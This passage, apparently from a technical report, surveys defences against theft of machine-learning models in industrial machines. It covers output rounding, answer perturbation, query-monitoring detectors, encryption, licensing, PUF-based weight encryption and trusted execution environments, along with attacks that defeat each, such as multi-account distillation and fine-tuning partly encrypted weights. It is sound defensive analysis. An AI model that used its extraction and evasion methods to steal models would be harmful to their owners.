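| One of three settings | 1.6 | 7,000 |

Returning one of three settings instead of the full number raises the minimum number of answers an attacker needs more than thirtyfold, but even 7,000 answers take only 12 minutes to collect at ten a second. Rounding is more effective against attacks that calculate the weights exactly, because they compare answers for inputs that are extremely close together, and rounding often makes those answers identical.

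*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT student report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, measured this effect on small networks with one numerical output. The attack by Carlini and colleagues succeeded in eight of nine trials on unrounded outputs, but failed in all nine when the researchers rounded the outputs to steps of about half a billionth, which they call the 32-bit setting. The rounding changed the outputs by only one part in ten billion on average, so the protection seemed to have no drawback.

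The students then wrote an attack for rounded outputs. It measures each slope over the longest distance it can without crossing a fold. If the output rises by 64 rounding steps over that distance, an error of one rounding step changes the measured slope by only about 1.5%. On networks with 20 or 40 inputs, this attack produced a useful copy in all six trials at the 20-bit setting and in five of six at 18 bits. At 16 bits it succeeded once, and at 14 bits or fewer it never did. The standard for "useful" was loose, allowing an average error of up to half the average size of the output.

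Coarse rounding defeats the attack because the extractor reaches the next fold before it can measure the slope accurately. More queries don't solve this. On a wider network, the attack used 31.5 million queries at 16 bits, and its copy still had an average error of 68%.

Rounding a feed of about 500 millimetres per minute to whole millimetres corresponds roughly to the students' 10-bit setting, and no machinist would notice the difference. It would probably stop this attack on the tool-wear model, which also has a single hidden layer. But that threshold does not hold for every network. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the attack produced a copy with an average error of about 11% even at 8 bits. Rounding is also unreliable for networks with curved units. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that rounding to four decimal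 places held the score for recovering weight directions to 0.33, but that longer steps raised it to 0.92.

Rounding does not protect some models. A regression tree sorts each input into one of a limited set of groups and returns that group's value. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding a tree's confidence scores had no effect on their attack, because the output value alone identified the group.

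The most drastic way to limit answers is to return only a label. Carlini and colleagues listed this in 2020 among several measures that would easily break their attack, but later attacks recover weights from labels alone. Labels are also enough to train a surrogate. In tests by Mei and colleagues on small colour photographs, the original classifier got 94.3% right, a surrogate trained on its probabilities got 91.1%, and one trained by a different method on labels alone got 89.0%.

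### Altering the answers

An operator can also return answers that are slightly wrong, chosen to mislead anyone who trains on them. Write $f(x_i)$ for the true probabilities on query $x_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ for the altered ones. The extractor trains a surrogate *g* on the altered answers as usual, by minimising the average loss ℓ, and ends up with weights $\theta^*$ that depend on the alterations. The defender chooses the alterations that make this surrogate as bad as possible on new inputs:

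$$\max_{\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_n}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(g_{\theta^*}(x),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde y_i - f(x_i)\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_k \tilde y_{i,k} = \arg\max_k f_k(x_i)$$

ε limits the total change to the probabilities, which must still add up to 1. The last condition keeps the most likely label the same, so a customer who reads only the label sees no difference.

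If the tool-wear model assigns 52% to full feed, 47% to reduced feed and 1% to stop, an ε of 0.2 allows the defender to move ten percentage points from reduced feed to stop. Full feed is still the recommendation, but a surrogate trained on the altered answer (52%, 37%, 11%) learns to treat this cut as much closer to a stop than it is.

The defender cannot solve the problem exactly, because the solution depends on the surrogate's structure and on queries the extractor has not yet sent. Practical methods use a substitute, such as maximising angular deviation (MAD), which *QUEEN* (2024) describes. Training on an answer shifts the surrogate's weights in some direction. MAD alters the answer so that this direction is as far as possible from the one the true answer would have produced.

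Extractors have several ways around such changes. The simplest is to ignore the probabilities and train on the top label, which the defender has promised not to change. Mei and colleagues conclude that these defences offer almost no protection against attacks that need only labels. If the operator adds fresh random noise to a numerical output, the extractor can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers reduces a typical error of 5 millimetres per minute to 0.5. An operator can prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same input, but the extractor can then average the answers to slightly different inputs, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls the smoothing attack.

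An attack called D-DAE learns to undo the alterations. According to *QUEEN*, it first uses a classifier to identify which defence the operator applies, then trains a second model to turn altered answers back into normal ones. An extractor can create training data for both steps by running published defences on its own models. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) presents an attack with the same two steps, tested against four defences on five datasets. It improved surrogate accuracy by up to 82% and also gave promising results against unknown defences on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

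*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) responded by making the optimisation account for the extractor's attempt to recover the true answers. The defender then looks for answers from which the true ones are hard to reconstruct. *ModelGuard* reports much better protection against adapted attacks than earlier methods, with a smaller loss of quality. A trade-off remains because larger alterations also mislead honest customers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) considers such defences difficult to use where quality matters.

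Altering answers is a worse defense for controllers that return a number, such as a feed rate, than for classifiers. A defender can alter a classifier's scores without changing its top label, but every alteration to a feed rate reaches the machine.

### Watching the queries

An operator that alters answers only for suspected extractors can make the alterations as large as it likes, but recognising extractors is difficult. PRADA, the first detector of extraction attacks on neural networks, measures how far each new query lies from an account's earlier ones. In ordinary use these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they do not. It catches attacks that mix real examples with slightly altered copies of them, but *HODA* (2021) notes that PRADA fails when the extractor sends natural samples. Mei and colleagues confirmed this by querying a model for handwritten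 digits with pictures of clothing. At a setting that accepted 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 96% of the malicious ones.

Their own defence, D-ADD, compares an account's recent queries with the data on which the operator trained the model. It keeps the last 16 or 32 queries from each account, in the form of the network's internal description of each picture, and groups them by predicted class. For each class it calculates the distance

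$$d = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_a \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_a)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where μ is the mean, Σ describes the spread, *r* stands for the training data and *a* for the account. For a single quantity such as temperature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the builder's recordings average 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, a customer with an average of 42 and a deviation of 6 scores 4 + 1 = 5. Someone who sends arbitrary signals with an average of 55 and a deviation of 9 scores 225 + 16 = 241. D-ADD adds up the distances, giving more weight to classes with more queries, and returns a random label when the total exceeds a threshold.

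The table gives accuracies in per cent from Mei and colleagues' tests, first without D-ADD and then with it. One attack queried the models with unrelated real pictures and used the probabilities they returned. The other generated its own pictures and used only the labels.

| Task | Original model | Copy from real pictures | Copy from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3 → 99.0 | 97.2 → 10.2 | 98.0 → 12.7 |
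| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 48.7 → 10.0 | 73.8 → 11.0 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.3 → 94.3 | 87.1 → 12.4 | 89.0 → 10.2 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 74.5 → 74.2 | 49.3 → 3.2 | 68.7 → 2.9 |
| Flowers, 17 classes (Flower-17) | 88.8 → 88.8 | 82.4 → 6.9 | 67.1 → 5.6 |

With D-ADD, the copies did little better than guessing, and the original lost at most 0.37 percentage points. Small alterations achieve far less. The D-ADD result also holds against attacks that use only labels.

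D-ADD, however, assumes that extractors have few genuine inputs. Mei and colleagues tested extractors who mixed genuine pictures with other queries, but kept the genuine ones to less than a tenth of the number of others. An extractor who had 5,000 genuine photographs and sent such a mixture to the ten-class model got a copy that was right 27% of the time. Using only the 5,000 genuine photographs raised this to 70%, and on the digit task 600 genuine digits were enough for 92%. A workshop with a year of its own cuts has only genuine inputs, and nothing about them would cause D-ADD to flag them.

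Extractors can also spread their queries over many accounts. A test on a single account needs enough queries from that account to tell a pattern from chance. If 1,000 accounts send 100 queries each, each looks like a small customer, but together they collect 100,000 answers. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that evading D-ADD would take thousands of accounts, which cost money to set up. A determined company can afford this. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customer requests. The network replaced accounts that Anthropic banned with new ones.

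Operators therefore have to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic says it has built tools that detect coordinated activity across large numbers of them, and it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers. In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three actions:

- Detect unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, or usage out of proportion to the subscription.
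- Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that the copied answers are worth less.
- Share information across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, to uncover campaigns spread over several of them.

The second recommendation could lead to the same contest as altering probabilities. According to the advisory, the accused companies check the quality of the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them.

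### Training against exact recovery

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed a defence that changes the network instead of its answers. They wanted several units to switch together, so that the jump in slope at a fold would mix those units' weights.

On its own, the unit $5 \times \max(0,\, 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 12)$ changes the two slopes by 10 and 15 at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$, a ratio of 1 to 1.5. A similar unit, $4 \times \max(0,\, 2.2x_1 + 2.8x_2 - 12.2)$, switches at the same point and changes the slopes by 8.8 and 11.2. With both units present, the extractor measures changes of 18.8 and 26.2, a ratio of 1 to 1.39, which matches neither unit.

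To make units similar, the method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over chosen pairs of units in the same layer, with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the two weights together. The extractor must recover a network layer by layer, so Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting only the first layer can be enough. The finished network needs no extra computing time.

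Kurian and Aysu trained protected versions of seven networks that recognize handwritten digits. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.92 percentage points to a gain of 0.83. The existing attack extracted the unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours, but did not extract the protected ones within the 48-hour limit. The tests covered only fully connected networks of ReLU units, the type used in the tool-wear model. Kurian and Aysu say that the method makes the attack harder in practice but does not improve theoretical security.

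In NC State University's article on the work, *Protecting the IP of AI Systems*, Aysu predicted that attackers would eventually find a way around such measures. They did so less than a year after the paper's presentation in December 2025. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined six protected networks in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* and found that similar units rarely switch together when the extractor takes small enough steps. In almost 1.6 million measurements with steps of about 0.00003, similar units never switched together.

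The old attack had failed for a different reason. It has to sort its measurements by unit, but it assigned two measurements to the same unit if as few as ten of 784 weights matched, so it grouped all the similar units together. Wu and colleagues instead compared all the available weights and the offset, which raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks. They did not extract the complete networks, but they did recover the layer the defence relied on.

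A builder could still add the penalty to the tool-wear model with little downside. It would stop a thief who runs the 2025 software unchanged, but not one who trains a surrogate, because that doesn't require separating the units.

### What works on a milling machine

The real tool-wear model returns only its choice of one of three settings. It can't return less, because the machine has to carry out that choice, so the owner can always observe it. An alteration that keeps the top label would therefore change nothing. The only remaining option is to return a wrong setting, as D-ADD does with its random labels. A random choice among the three settings would give full feed a third of the time, which could break a badly worn tool and ruin the workpiece.

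This would also happen to honest customers, because a new alloy, a replaced sensor or an unusually hot summer can make genuine readings differ from the builder's recordings. Mei and colleagues tested a similar case with digits and photographs from other sources. At a threshold that accepted 95% of these honest queries, their detector let through at most 6% of the malicious ones, but one honest query in twenty would have received a random answer. Raising the threshold reduces such errors but lets more malicious queries through. A machine that makes ten decisions a second cannot tolerate the occasional errors that a photo service might accept.

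Deliberately wrong outputs also make safety approval harder. An assessor examines how a machine behaves under stated conditions, and may well refuse to accept behaviour that starts when a statistical test triggers it, perhaps in the middle of a cut. Fixed rounding is easier to approve, because the builder can state the largest possible error in advance and test the machine with the rounding in place.

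Monitoring loses most of its value on a machine without a network connection. The edge device can run a detector, but it can't send alerts or compare activity with other accounts. A limit on the number of answers doesn't help either, because ordinary operation at ten answers a second produces 72 million answers in a year of 250 eight-hour days, about 10,000 times the theoretical minimum for copying the model.

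The device can check whether sensor readings are physically possible. A tool does not cool by 60 degrees in a tenth of a second, so random test signals would stand out. The safe response is to stop the machine and request service, as the device should do for a broken sensor anyway. This check slows crude extraction, because the thief has to send signals that change as gradually as real ones. It has no effect on a customer who only records the machine at work.

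### When to keep the model on a server

A builder that runs the model on its own server can use all of these defences except deliberate errors in answers that matter for safety. The weights never reach the customer, so nobody can copy them from the machine. The builder can also see the queries, compare accounts, and cut off a suspected extractor. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that an easily accessible service invites attacks. A customer can still extract the model through its answers, and one who sends only genuine data is as hard to recognise on a server as on a machine.

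| | Model on the builder's server | Model in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Requires breaking into the builder's systems, or an insider | Possible for anyone who gets into the device |
| Seeing the queries | Builder sees all of them | Builder sees none if the device is offline |
| Response to suspected extraction | Block the account or limit its queries | Only what the device can do by itself |
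| Delay | Travel time over the network on top of computing | Computing only |
| Network failure | No answers until the connection returns | No effect |
| Process data | Leave the factory | Can stay in the factory |
| If the builder ends the service | The function disappears | The machine keeps working |

The choice depends mainly on how much delay the process can tolerate. Maintenance forecasts can take hours, feed control allows no delay, and visual inspection falls in between. A camera that inspects one part every two seconds allows a few tenths of a second of delay, but if each picture is 5 megabytes, it needs a steady connection of 20 megabits per second.

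Relying on an online service is a serious risk for production, even when the connection is reliable. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and the customer cannot choose when. The customer also needs the service for as long as the machine runs, which may be decades, and in that time the builder can raise prices, discontinue the service or go bankrupt. A customer with a strong negotiating position may demand a copy of the model in case the service ends, and the builder then has to protect that copy as well.

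Builders can divide the work between the machine and the server. A milling machine could keep only the small network that decides from second to second when to slow down, while a larger model on the server uses each day's recordings to plan tool changes and choose cutting speeds for new jobs. This keeps the model that cost more to develop off the machine. The protection fails if the builder also installs a full local version to bridge network outages, because a thief can then run that version on a bench by unplugging the network cable.

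## Encrypting a model and tying it to one machine

Machine builders had to protect controller programs against copying long before they shipped trained models. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that reads a machine's sensors and switches its motors and valves. Its program can contain as much know-how as a model, so controller manufacturers supply tools that encrypt these programs and tie them to particular hardware.

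Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* (2022), a software-protection manual from a German controller manufacturer, describes three measures. Encryption makes the program files unreadable, signing prevents anyone from replacing them unnoticed, and access rights determine which engineers can open which parts of a project. Builders need to combine these measures, because an encrypted project still opens in Beckhoff's programming software if no access rights are set, and anyone can bypass access rights by reading unencrypted files through the operating system.

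According to the manual, these functions are available only for the PLC part of the software. The tool-wear model's 1,539 numbers would fit into a PLC program as a table of constants, so the program's encryption would cover them. A larger model that the machine loads from a separate file needs its own encryption.

### From the build server to the machine

Training produces an unencrypted model file on the builder's server. The server encrypts this file with a random key and a published cipher such as AES. A builder with 2,000 machines can encrypt the model once, then encrypt a copy of the short key for each machine so that only that machine can decrypt its copy. Someone who copies the encrypted model file cannot read it, but an insider can still take the unencrypted version from the builder's server.

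The server also signs each update by computing a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and processing it with a private key that never leaves the builder. The machine checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the update if even one bit has changed. Signing is meant to stop a thief from installing an altered control program that writes the decrypted weights to a memory stick, but it does not hide the contents of the update.

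Secure boot applies the same check each time the machine starts. The processor contains a permanent copy of the builder's public key and uses it to check the first piece of software it loads. That software checks the operating system, which checks the control program. Without secure boot, a thief could start the machine from a different operating system and search the disk for the model's decryption key. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found secure boot practical even on microcontrollers too weak for several other defences. But secure boot only confirms where the software came from, so a thief can still exploit a mistake in properly signed software.

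The machine must also have a way to obtain the key. Installing an encrypted program on a Beckhoff controller sets up that controller to decrypt it, and a copy of the program file won't run on another controller. According to the manual, a complete disk image does run on an identical controller. This is convenient for series production, but a counterfeiter who buys the same controller could also use a disk image to run the program.

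A licence tied to the hardware closes this gap. The builder's engineer creates a request file for one controller or dongle (a small plug-in device that identifies itself electronically). The builder signs the request, which turns it into a licence for that device alone. Beckhoff's software checks the licence at startup and then about every two minutes, and the builder's program determines what happens if the licence is missing. Beckhoff requires a dongle on other manufacturers' computers because it considers licences on them insecure without one.

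A licence check is an instruction in the program, so a thief who can edit the program can remove it. Beckhoff warns that anyone can easily find the licence number in an unencrypted program and change it with a simple file editor, so builders should encrypt the program as well. Keeping the decryption key in the dongle gives stronger protection, because the file stays unreadable without the dongle even if a thief removes the check. Builders who use several brands of controller can buy licensing separately. The OPC Foundation's *CodeMeter AxProtector & IxProtector* describes one such product, from Wibu-Systems, which works with a dongle or a software licence and supports PLC systems such as CODESYS and B&R.

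| Step | Thief it stops | Thief it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the file | Someone who copies a backup or update package | An insider on the build server |
| Signing updates | Someone who installs a program altered to leak the weights | Someone who only reads files |
| Secure boot | Someone who starts the machine with other software | Someone who exploits a mistake in signed software |
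| Licence tied to the device | A counterfeiter who clones the disk onto identical hardware | A machine owner who reads the memory |

### One key for a whole product line

All of this depends on the keys, and a key shared by many devices is especially dangerous. Siemens' security advisory *SSA-568427* (11 October 2022) disclosed that its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers contained a built-in private key, common to a whole product family, that was no longer sufficiently protected. An attacker could discover the key by attacking a single controller, then use it to read confidential configuration data in any project that relied on it and to attack the older form of communication with operator panels and engineering computers. Siemens rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

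*The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* reports that researchers at Claroty, the security company that found the problem, used an earlier flaw to get around the controller's memory protection, run their own code and read out the key. Claroty says an attacker with the key would have full control over every controller in the affected product line. *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families*, an advisory from the US government agency CISA, gives the narrower consequences that Siemens listed.

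Tech Newsday's *Hard-coded keys in some Siemens PLCs can be cracked, say researchers* explains why Siemens used a shared key. When these controllers came out about ten years earlier, industrial control systems had no way to distribute and manage individual keys, largely because of the work this would have created for integrators and users. A later version of Siemens' engineering software introduced key management based on TLS, the protocol that secures websites.

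Individual keys protect a model less than they protect configuration data, because configuration data differ from customer to customer while every milling machine contains the same weights. Individual keys become useful when the builder releases a new version. If all machines share a key, a thief who has extracted it can decrypt every later update without touching a machine again. With individual keys and a new model key for each release, the builder can stop sending updates to a machine it knows to be compromised, which leaves the thief with the old model.

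### Plain weights in memory

The machine decrypts the model's weights into its working memory before it computes an answer, and they normally stay there until the machine is switched off. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component, explains that an attacker with full control of a device can copy an encrypted model as the software loads it. Most programs that run models are open source, which makes the loading step easy to find.

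The best measurements of how often encryption protects models come from phone apps. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. The researchers identified encrypted models by their random-looking bytes. In 602 of those 1,468 apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could steal one by downloading the app and unpacking it.

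To extract the encrypted models, the researchers ran apps on their own phones and searched the memory. They tried 82 apps but could start the machine-learning function in only 29, partly because many of the others were banking and loan apps that required a local account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29. The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. The same models also appeared in other apps, 347 in total.

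Many developers made their models easier to steal by not erasing the decrypted copy before the app released the memory holding it. Sun and colleagues' tool found such copies for 12 of the 15 models they describe in detail. Extra encryption did not help one loan app, which encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The tool still found the decrypted models in memory. Erasing the decrypted file after loading would remove one copy, but the copy that the program computes with has to stay in memory.

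App developers who had bought a model also often left its licence file unprotected in the app, and anyone could copy it into another app. The researchers found 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence. In one case, 12 companies shared a single licence. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline, but had no means of counting the devices that used it. A builder whose machines are offline has the same difficulty counting the devices that use its model.

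Later studies found similar weaknesses. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 study of about 210,000 Android apps in which extraction from the app packages succeeded for 49% of all models and 34% of unique models. They also describe DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). It finds the parts of the app that run the model and operates them with a script, so it doesn't have to recover the weights. By contrast, *THEMIS* (2025) reports that an earlier method of extracting models from memory failed on nearly half the encrypted models in a pilot study of several apps. The studies selected apps and defined success in different ways, so their percentages don't show whether protection is getting better or worse.

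These rates also don't carry over directly to factories. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (*SoK*, 2024) reviewed model theft from devices and concluded that ordinary encryption is highly effective against large-scale extraction, because reading a model from memory takes manual work for each app and requires knowing what the model looks like there. But a machine builder's rival wants only one model and can spend weeks on it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) observe that many attacks on phone models rely on strong assumptions about the attacker's access. Someone who has bought the milling machine meets most of those assumptions, though analysis tools as convenient as those for Android may not exist for a controller with an unusual operating system.

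### Why compiling does not hide a model

Some developers avoid having a separate model file by compiling the network. A compiler such as TVM converts each operation, for example "multiply by these weights and add", into instructions for a particular processor. The result is an ordinary program whose layers are not visible at a glance. Compiling makes models faster and smaller, and may also seem to protect them.

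*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reverses the process. The tool splits the program into its functions and uses a large language model to identify the operation each one performs, such as a convolution or an average. It then runs the program on an arbitrary input, records which numbers each function reads from memory, and uses them to rebuild the layers and weights.

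The researchers tested it on 96 compiled programs made from 12 well-known networks. The language model recognised 99% of the operations in programs from the TVM compiler and 98% in those from another compiler, GLOW. After the remaining errors were corrected, some by hand, the tool recovered nearly identical models from all 88 programs with full-precision weights. The other eight programs stored their weights as low-precision integers, as many edge devices do. Copies of these models chose the same label as the original, out of 1,000 possible labels, for an average of 72% of test pictures. This figure varied a lot with the method used to reduce precision. It was at least 73% for all four networks under the better method, but the lowest result overall was 26%.

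This loss of quality gives little protection, because a thief who just wants a working copy can leave the program compiled and run it on the same type of processor. A thief would need to decompile it to move the model to different hardware, train it further or search it for weaknesses. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation, which disguises the program's instructions, would disrupt their tool. But the compilers don't support it directly, and it could make the model slower or less accurate.

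### A key that comes from the chip

A key stored in a machine can be stolen like any other data. A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets the machine produce the key when needed instead of storing it. A PUF is a circuit whose output depends on very slight manufacturing differences in transistors and wires, which make each chip unique even when the design is the same.

In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a chain of switches. A string of bits called the challenge sets the signals' paths through the switches, and the output bit records which signal arrives first. The paths are designed to be equally long, so the result depends on manufacturing differences. Repeating the race with other challenges yields more bits, which together form the response. Another chip given the same challenges produces a different response.

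A PUF can sometimes be made without a special circuit. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, an Austrian research centre, is experimenting with ordinary memory chips instead. Reading one row of such a chip very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and which bits flip depends on the individual chip.

Temperature and ageing can change a few bits of a PUF's response. A single wrong bit in a key is enough to garble the data it decrypts, so practical designs add error correction.

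### The Hagenberg scheme

The centre's researchers used PUFs to tie a neural network to one production machine. *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) describes a method that encrypts only some of the weights. The model still runs on a copied machine, but it gives bad answers. The researchers expected this protection to be less obvious to a thief than one that stops the model from starting, and to take less computing time than decrypting all the weights.

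The software selects a set of weights and picks a random challenge $c_e$ for each selected weight $w_e$. The PUF's response $f(c_e)$ serves as the key. The software combines weight and key by XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same:

$$p_e = w_e \oplus f(c_e)$$

Applying the same key again restores the weight, because every bit that the key flipped flips back:

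$$p_e \oplus f(c_e) = w_e \oplus f(c_e) \oplus f(c_e) = w_e$$

Suppose a weight is stored as the 8-bit number 01101001, which is 105, and the milling machine's PUF responds with 11000101.

| | Bits | Value as a signed number |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 01101001 | 105 |
| Response of the right machine | 11000101 | |
| Encrypted weight | 10101100 | −84 |
| Decrypted on the right machine | 01101001 | 105 |
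| Response of a cloned machine | 00110110 | |
| "Decrypted" on the clone | 10011010 | −102 |

The machine stores the encrypted weights with helper data, which list the position of each encrypted weight and its challenge. When the model loads, the software sends the challenges to the PUF and restores the weights. The builder can encrypt the weights on the machine or record each machine's PUF responses in a database before delivery. If the chip that contains the PUF fails, the builder has to encrypt the model again for the replacement.

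The method resembles the one-time pad, a cipher that is provably unbreakable if the key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Dorfmeister and colleagues acknowledge that real PUFs will probably not meet these conditions, since their responses are usually too short and not fully random. Every update also needs new challenges, because if an old and a new weight share a key, XORing the two encrypted versions cancels the key and shows exactly which bits changed.

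The researchers tested the scheme on four small models trained from online tutorials. Two classified images (handwritten digits and items of clothing), one recognised eight spoken commands, and one judged whether film reviews were positive. The researchers encrypted between 5% and 40% of the weights in a single layer of each model, using ten random selections of weights. Encrypting 5% significantly reduced accuracy in all four models. The film-review model did no better than guessing with 10 to 20% encrypted, and the researchers considered encrypting about 20% sufficient overall.

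Encrypting such a small share of the weights probably does so much damage because of how computers store fractions. TensorFlow, the software used in the tests, normally stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, and eight of those bits set its order of magnitude. When a random key scrambles these bits, about half the encrypted weights end up larger than 2 in absolute value, many of them vastly larger, while trained weights are mostly well below 1. An 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, so models on edge devices that use 8-bit weights may lose less accuracy when the same percentage is encrypted, but the tests did not cover this.

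The helper data take up 12 bytes per encrypted weight, three times the size of a 32-bit weight. For the digit model with 20% of the layer encrypted, the paper reports a total of about 2.3 MiB, which overstates the storage needed by a factor of ten. The layer has 100,352 weights, so 20% is 20,070 weights, which need 0.23 MiB at 12 bytes each.

The evidence has more serious gaps. The researchers simulated the PUF, so their tests provide no information about unstable responses, and they did not measure speed. They considered only a thief who has the files but cannot run them on the original machine or query its PUF, such as someone who steals a backup. The customer who owns the milling machine can do both. The software also leaves the entire model decrypted in memory after loading, where a thief would find it with the methods used on phone apps.

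Making a stolen model give wrong answers is also a questionable way to protect a machine that cuts metal. If ageing changed some of the PUF's responses, a paying customer's machine would load the wrong weights and keep choosing feed rates, with no sign of a fault until a tool broke. The builder can prevent this by storing a hash of the correct weights and stopping the machine if the loaded weights do not match it. However, a thief's copy would then stop too, which would reveal the protection.

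### Repairing a partly encrypted model

Encrypting 20% of a layer leaves the other 80% readable. In a fine-tuning attack, a thief keeps the readable weights and trains replacements for the encrypted ones on a modest amount of data. *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), a summary of the project by DEPS, the research programme behind it, calls such attacks on partly encrypted models a "major threat".

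The helper data in the Hagenberg scheme make this easier, because a thief can use them to find which weights are false. The simplest fix is to set those weights to zero. Neural networks often still work reasonably well with a fifth of a layer's weights missing, since a missing weight does far less harm than a huge random one. Dorfmeister and colleagues measured accuracy only with the encrypted weights left in place or wrongly decrypted, so their results do not show how well the model would work if a thief removed them.

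Encrypting 20% of the first layer of the tool-wear model hides 256 weights. A thief who has the file can read the other 1,283 numbers and would set the hidden weights to zero, leaving each unit with about 16 of its 20 inputs. Training can then find replacements for the missing weights. This requires at least 1,300 answers from the model, counting 8 bits per weight and using the same method that gave a minimum of 7,000 for copying the whole model. A workshop that logs 400 cuts a day collects that many in less than a week, though the log would contain few badly worn tools.

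The researchers hoped that a small loss of accuracy would help against such attacks, because the thief might not identify its cause, but they said this still needed confirmation. It seems unlikely to work against a thief who knows the method, and the researchers assume that the method is public.

DEPS describes another attack as less likely to succeed. A thief who knows a weight's true value, perhaps from an older unencrypted release, can XOR it with the encrypted value to get the PUF's response to that weight's challenge. Each weight has its own challenge, so this doesn't directly reveal any other weight.

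The obvious remedy for fine-tuning is to encrypt the whole model, which would force a thief to train a surrogate from scratch. For the tool-wear model, this would take 1,539 × 12 bytes, or about 18 kilobytes, of helper data, which almost any device could store. For a model with millions of weights, the builder can obtain one short key from the PUF and use a standard cipher to stretch it into as many key bits as the file requires. The DEPS summary says that a block cipher used in this way protects better than simple XOR with a one-time key and is only slightly slower.

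The project's later prototype, developed with industrial partners, also keeps the model encrypted in memory and decrypts the protected weights only while computing. At ten decisions a second, a tool-wear model with 256 encrypted weights would have to decrypt 2,560 weights every second. The summary gives no measured speeds. Dorfmeister and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker who can observe the running program only has to wait until every weight has appeared once. The tool-wear model uses all its weights for every decision, so a tenth of a second would be enough. To prevent this, the machine has to decrypt and compute where its owner cannot observe it, for example in a trusted execution environment.

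## Running a model inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose code and memory cannot be read by the rest of the device, including the operating system. Arm's TrustZone, for example, divides a processor into a normal world for ordinary software and a secure world with its own memory. Intel's SGX creates protected areas called enclaves. A customer who controls all the other software can see what enters and leaves the TEE, but not the computation in between. Physical attacks on the chip can bypass this protection.

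The builder must get the model into the TEE without exposing it on the way, and *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The TEE sends the builder an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running in the TEE. The builder checks this and sends the decryption key over a secure connection that ends inside the TEE. The machine then downloads the encrypted model, and the TEE decrypts it in its own memory. A thief who searches the machine's ordinary memory, as researchers did with phone apps, finds only the encrypted file.

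The builder can run the whole tool-wear model inside the TEE. The model takes up 6 kilobytes and needs 1,472 multiplications per decision, or about 15,000 a second, which is very little even for a slow processor. Sensor readings enter the TEE, and the chosen setting comes out. The builder needs a controller whose TEE accepts the builder's own software, which some machines already in the field lack. The machine's owner can still extract the model through its answers.

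### Why larger models do not fit

An inspection camera needs a much larger model than the tool-wear one. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two widely used image-recognition networks, take up 43 and 90 megabytes, thousands of times as much. TEEs suit small jobs such as managing keys. According to *FlexServe* (2026), TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory, for example eight. A language model with 8 billion weights needs 7.5 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight. Permanently reserving that much memory slows down the device's other software, while releasing it after each answer makes the user wait about 2.5 times as long for the first word of the next answer.

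In most devices, the TEE also excludes the graphics chip (GPU), which runs neural networks quickly because it does many multiplications at once. *TEE-X* (2026) describes a system for vision models on edge devices that does all its protected computing on the main processor, because using the GPU could expose the weights. Mao and colleagues' figures imply that, on a laptop with SGX, an image model took more than 20 times as long inside the TEE as unprotected on the GPU. Their language models did not fit into the enclave.

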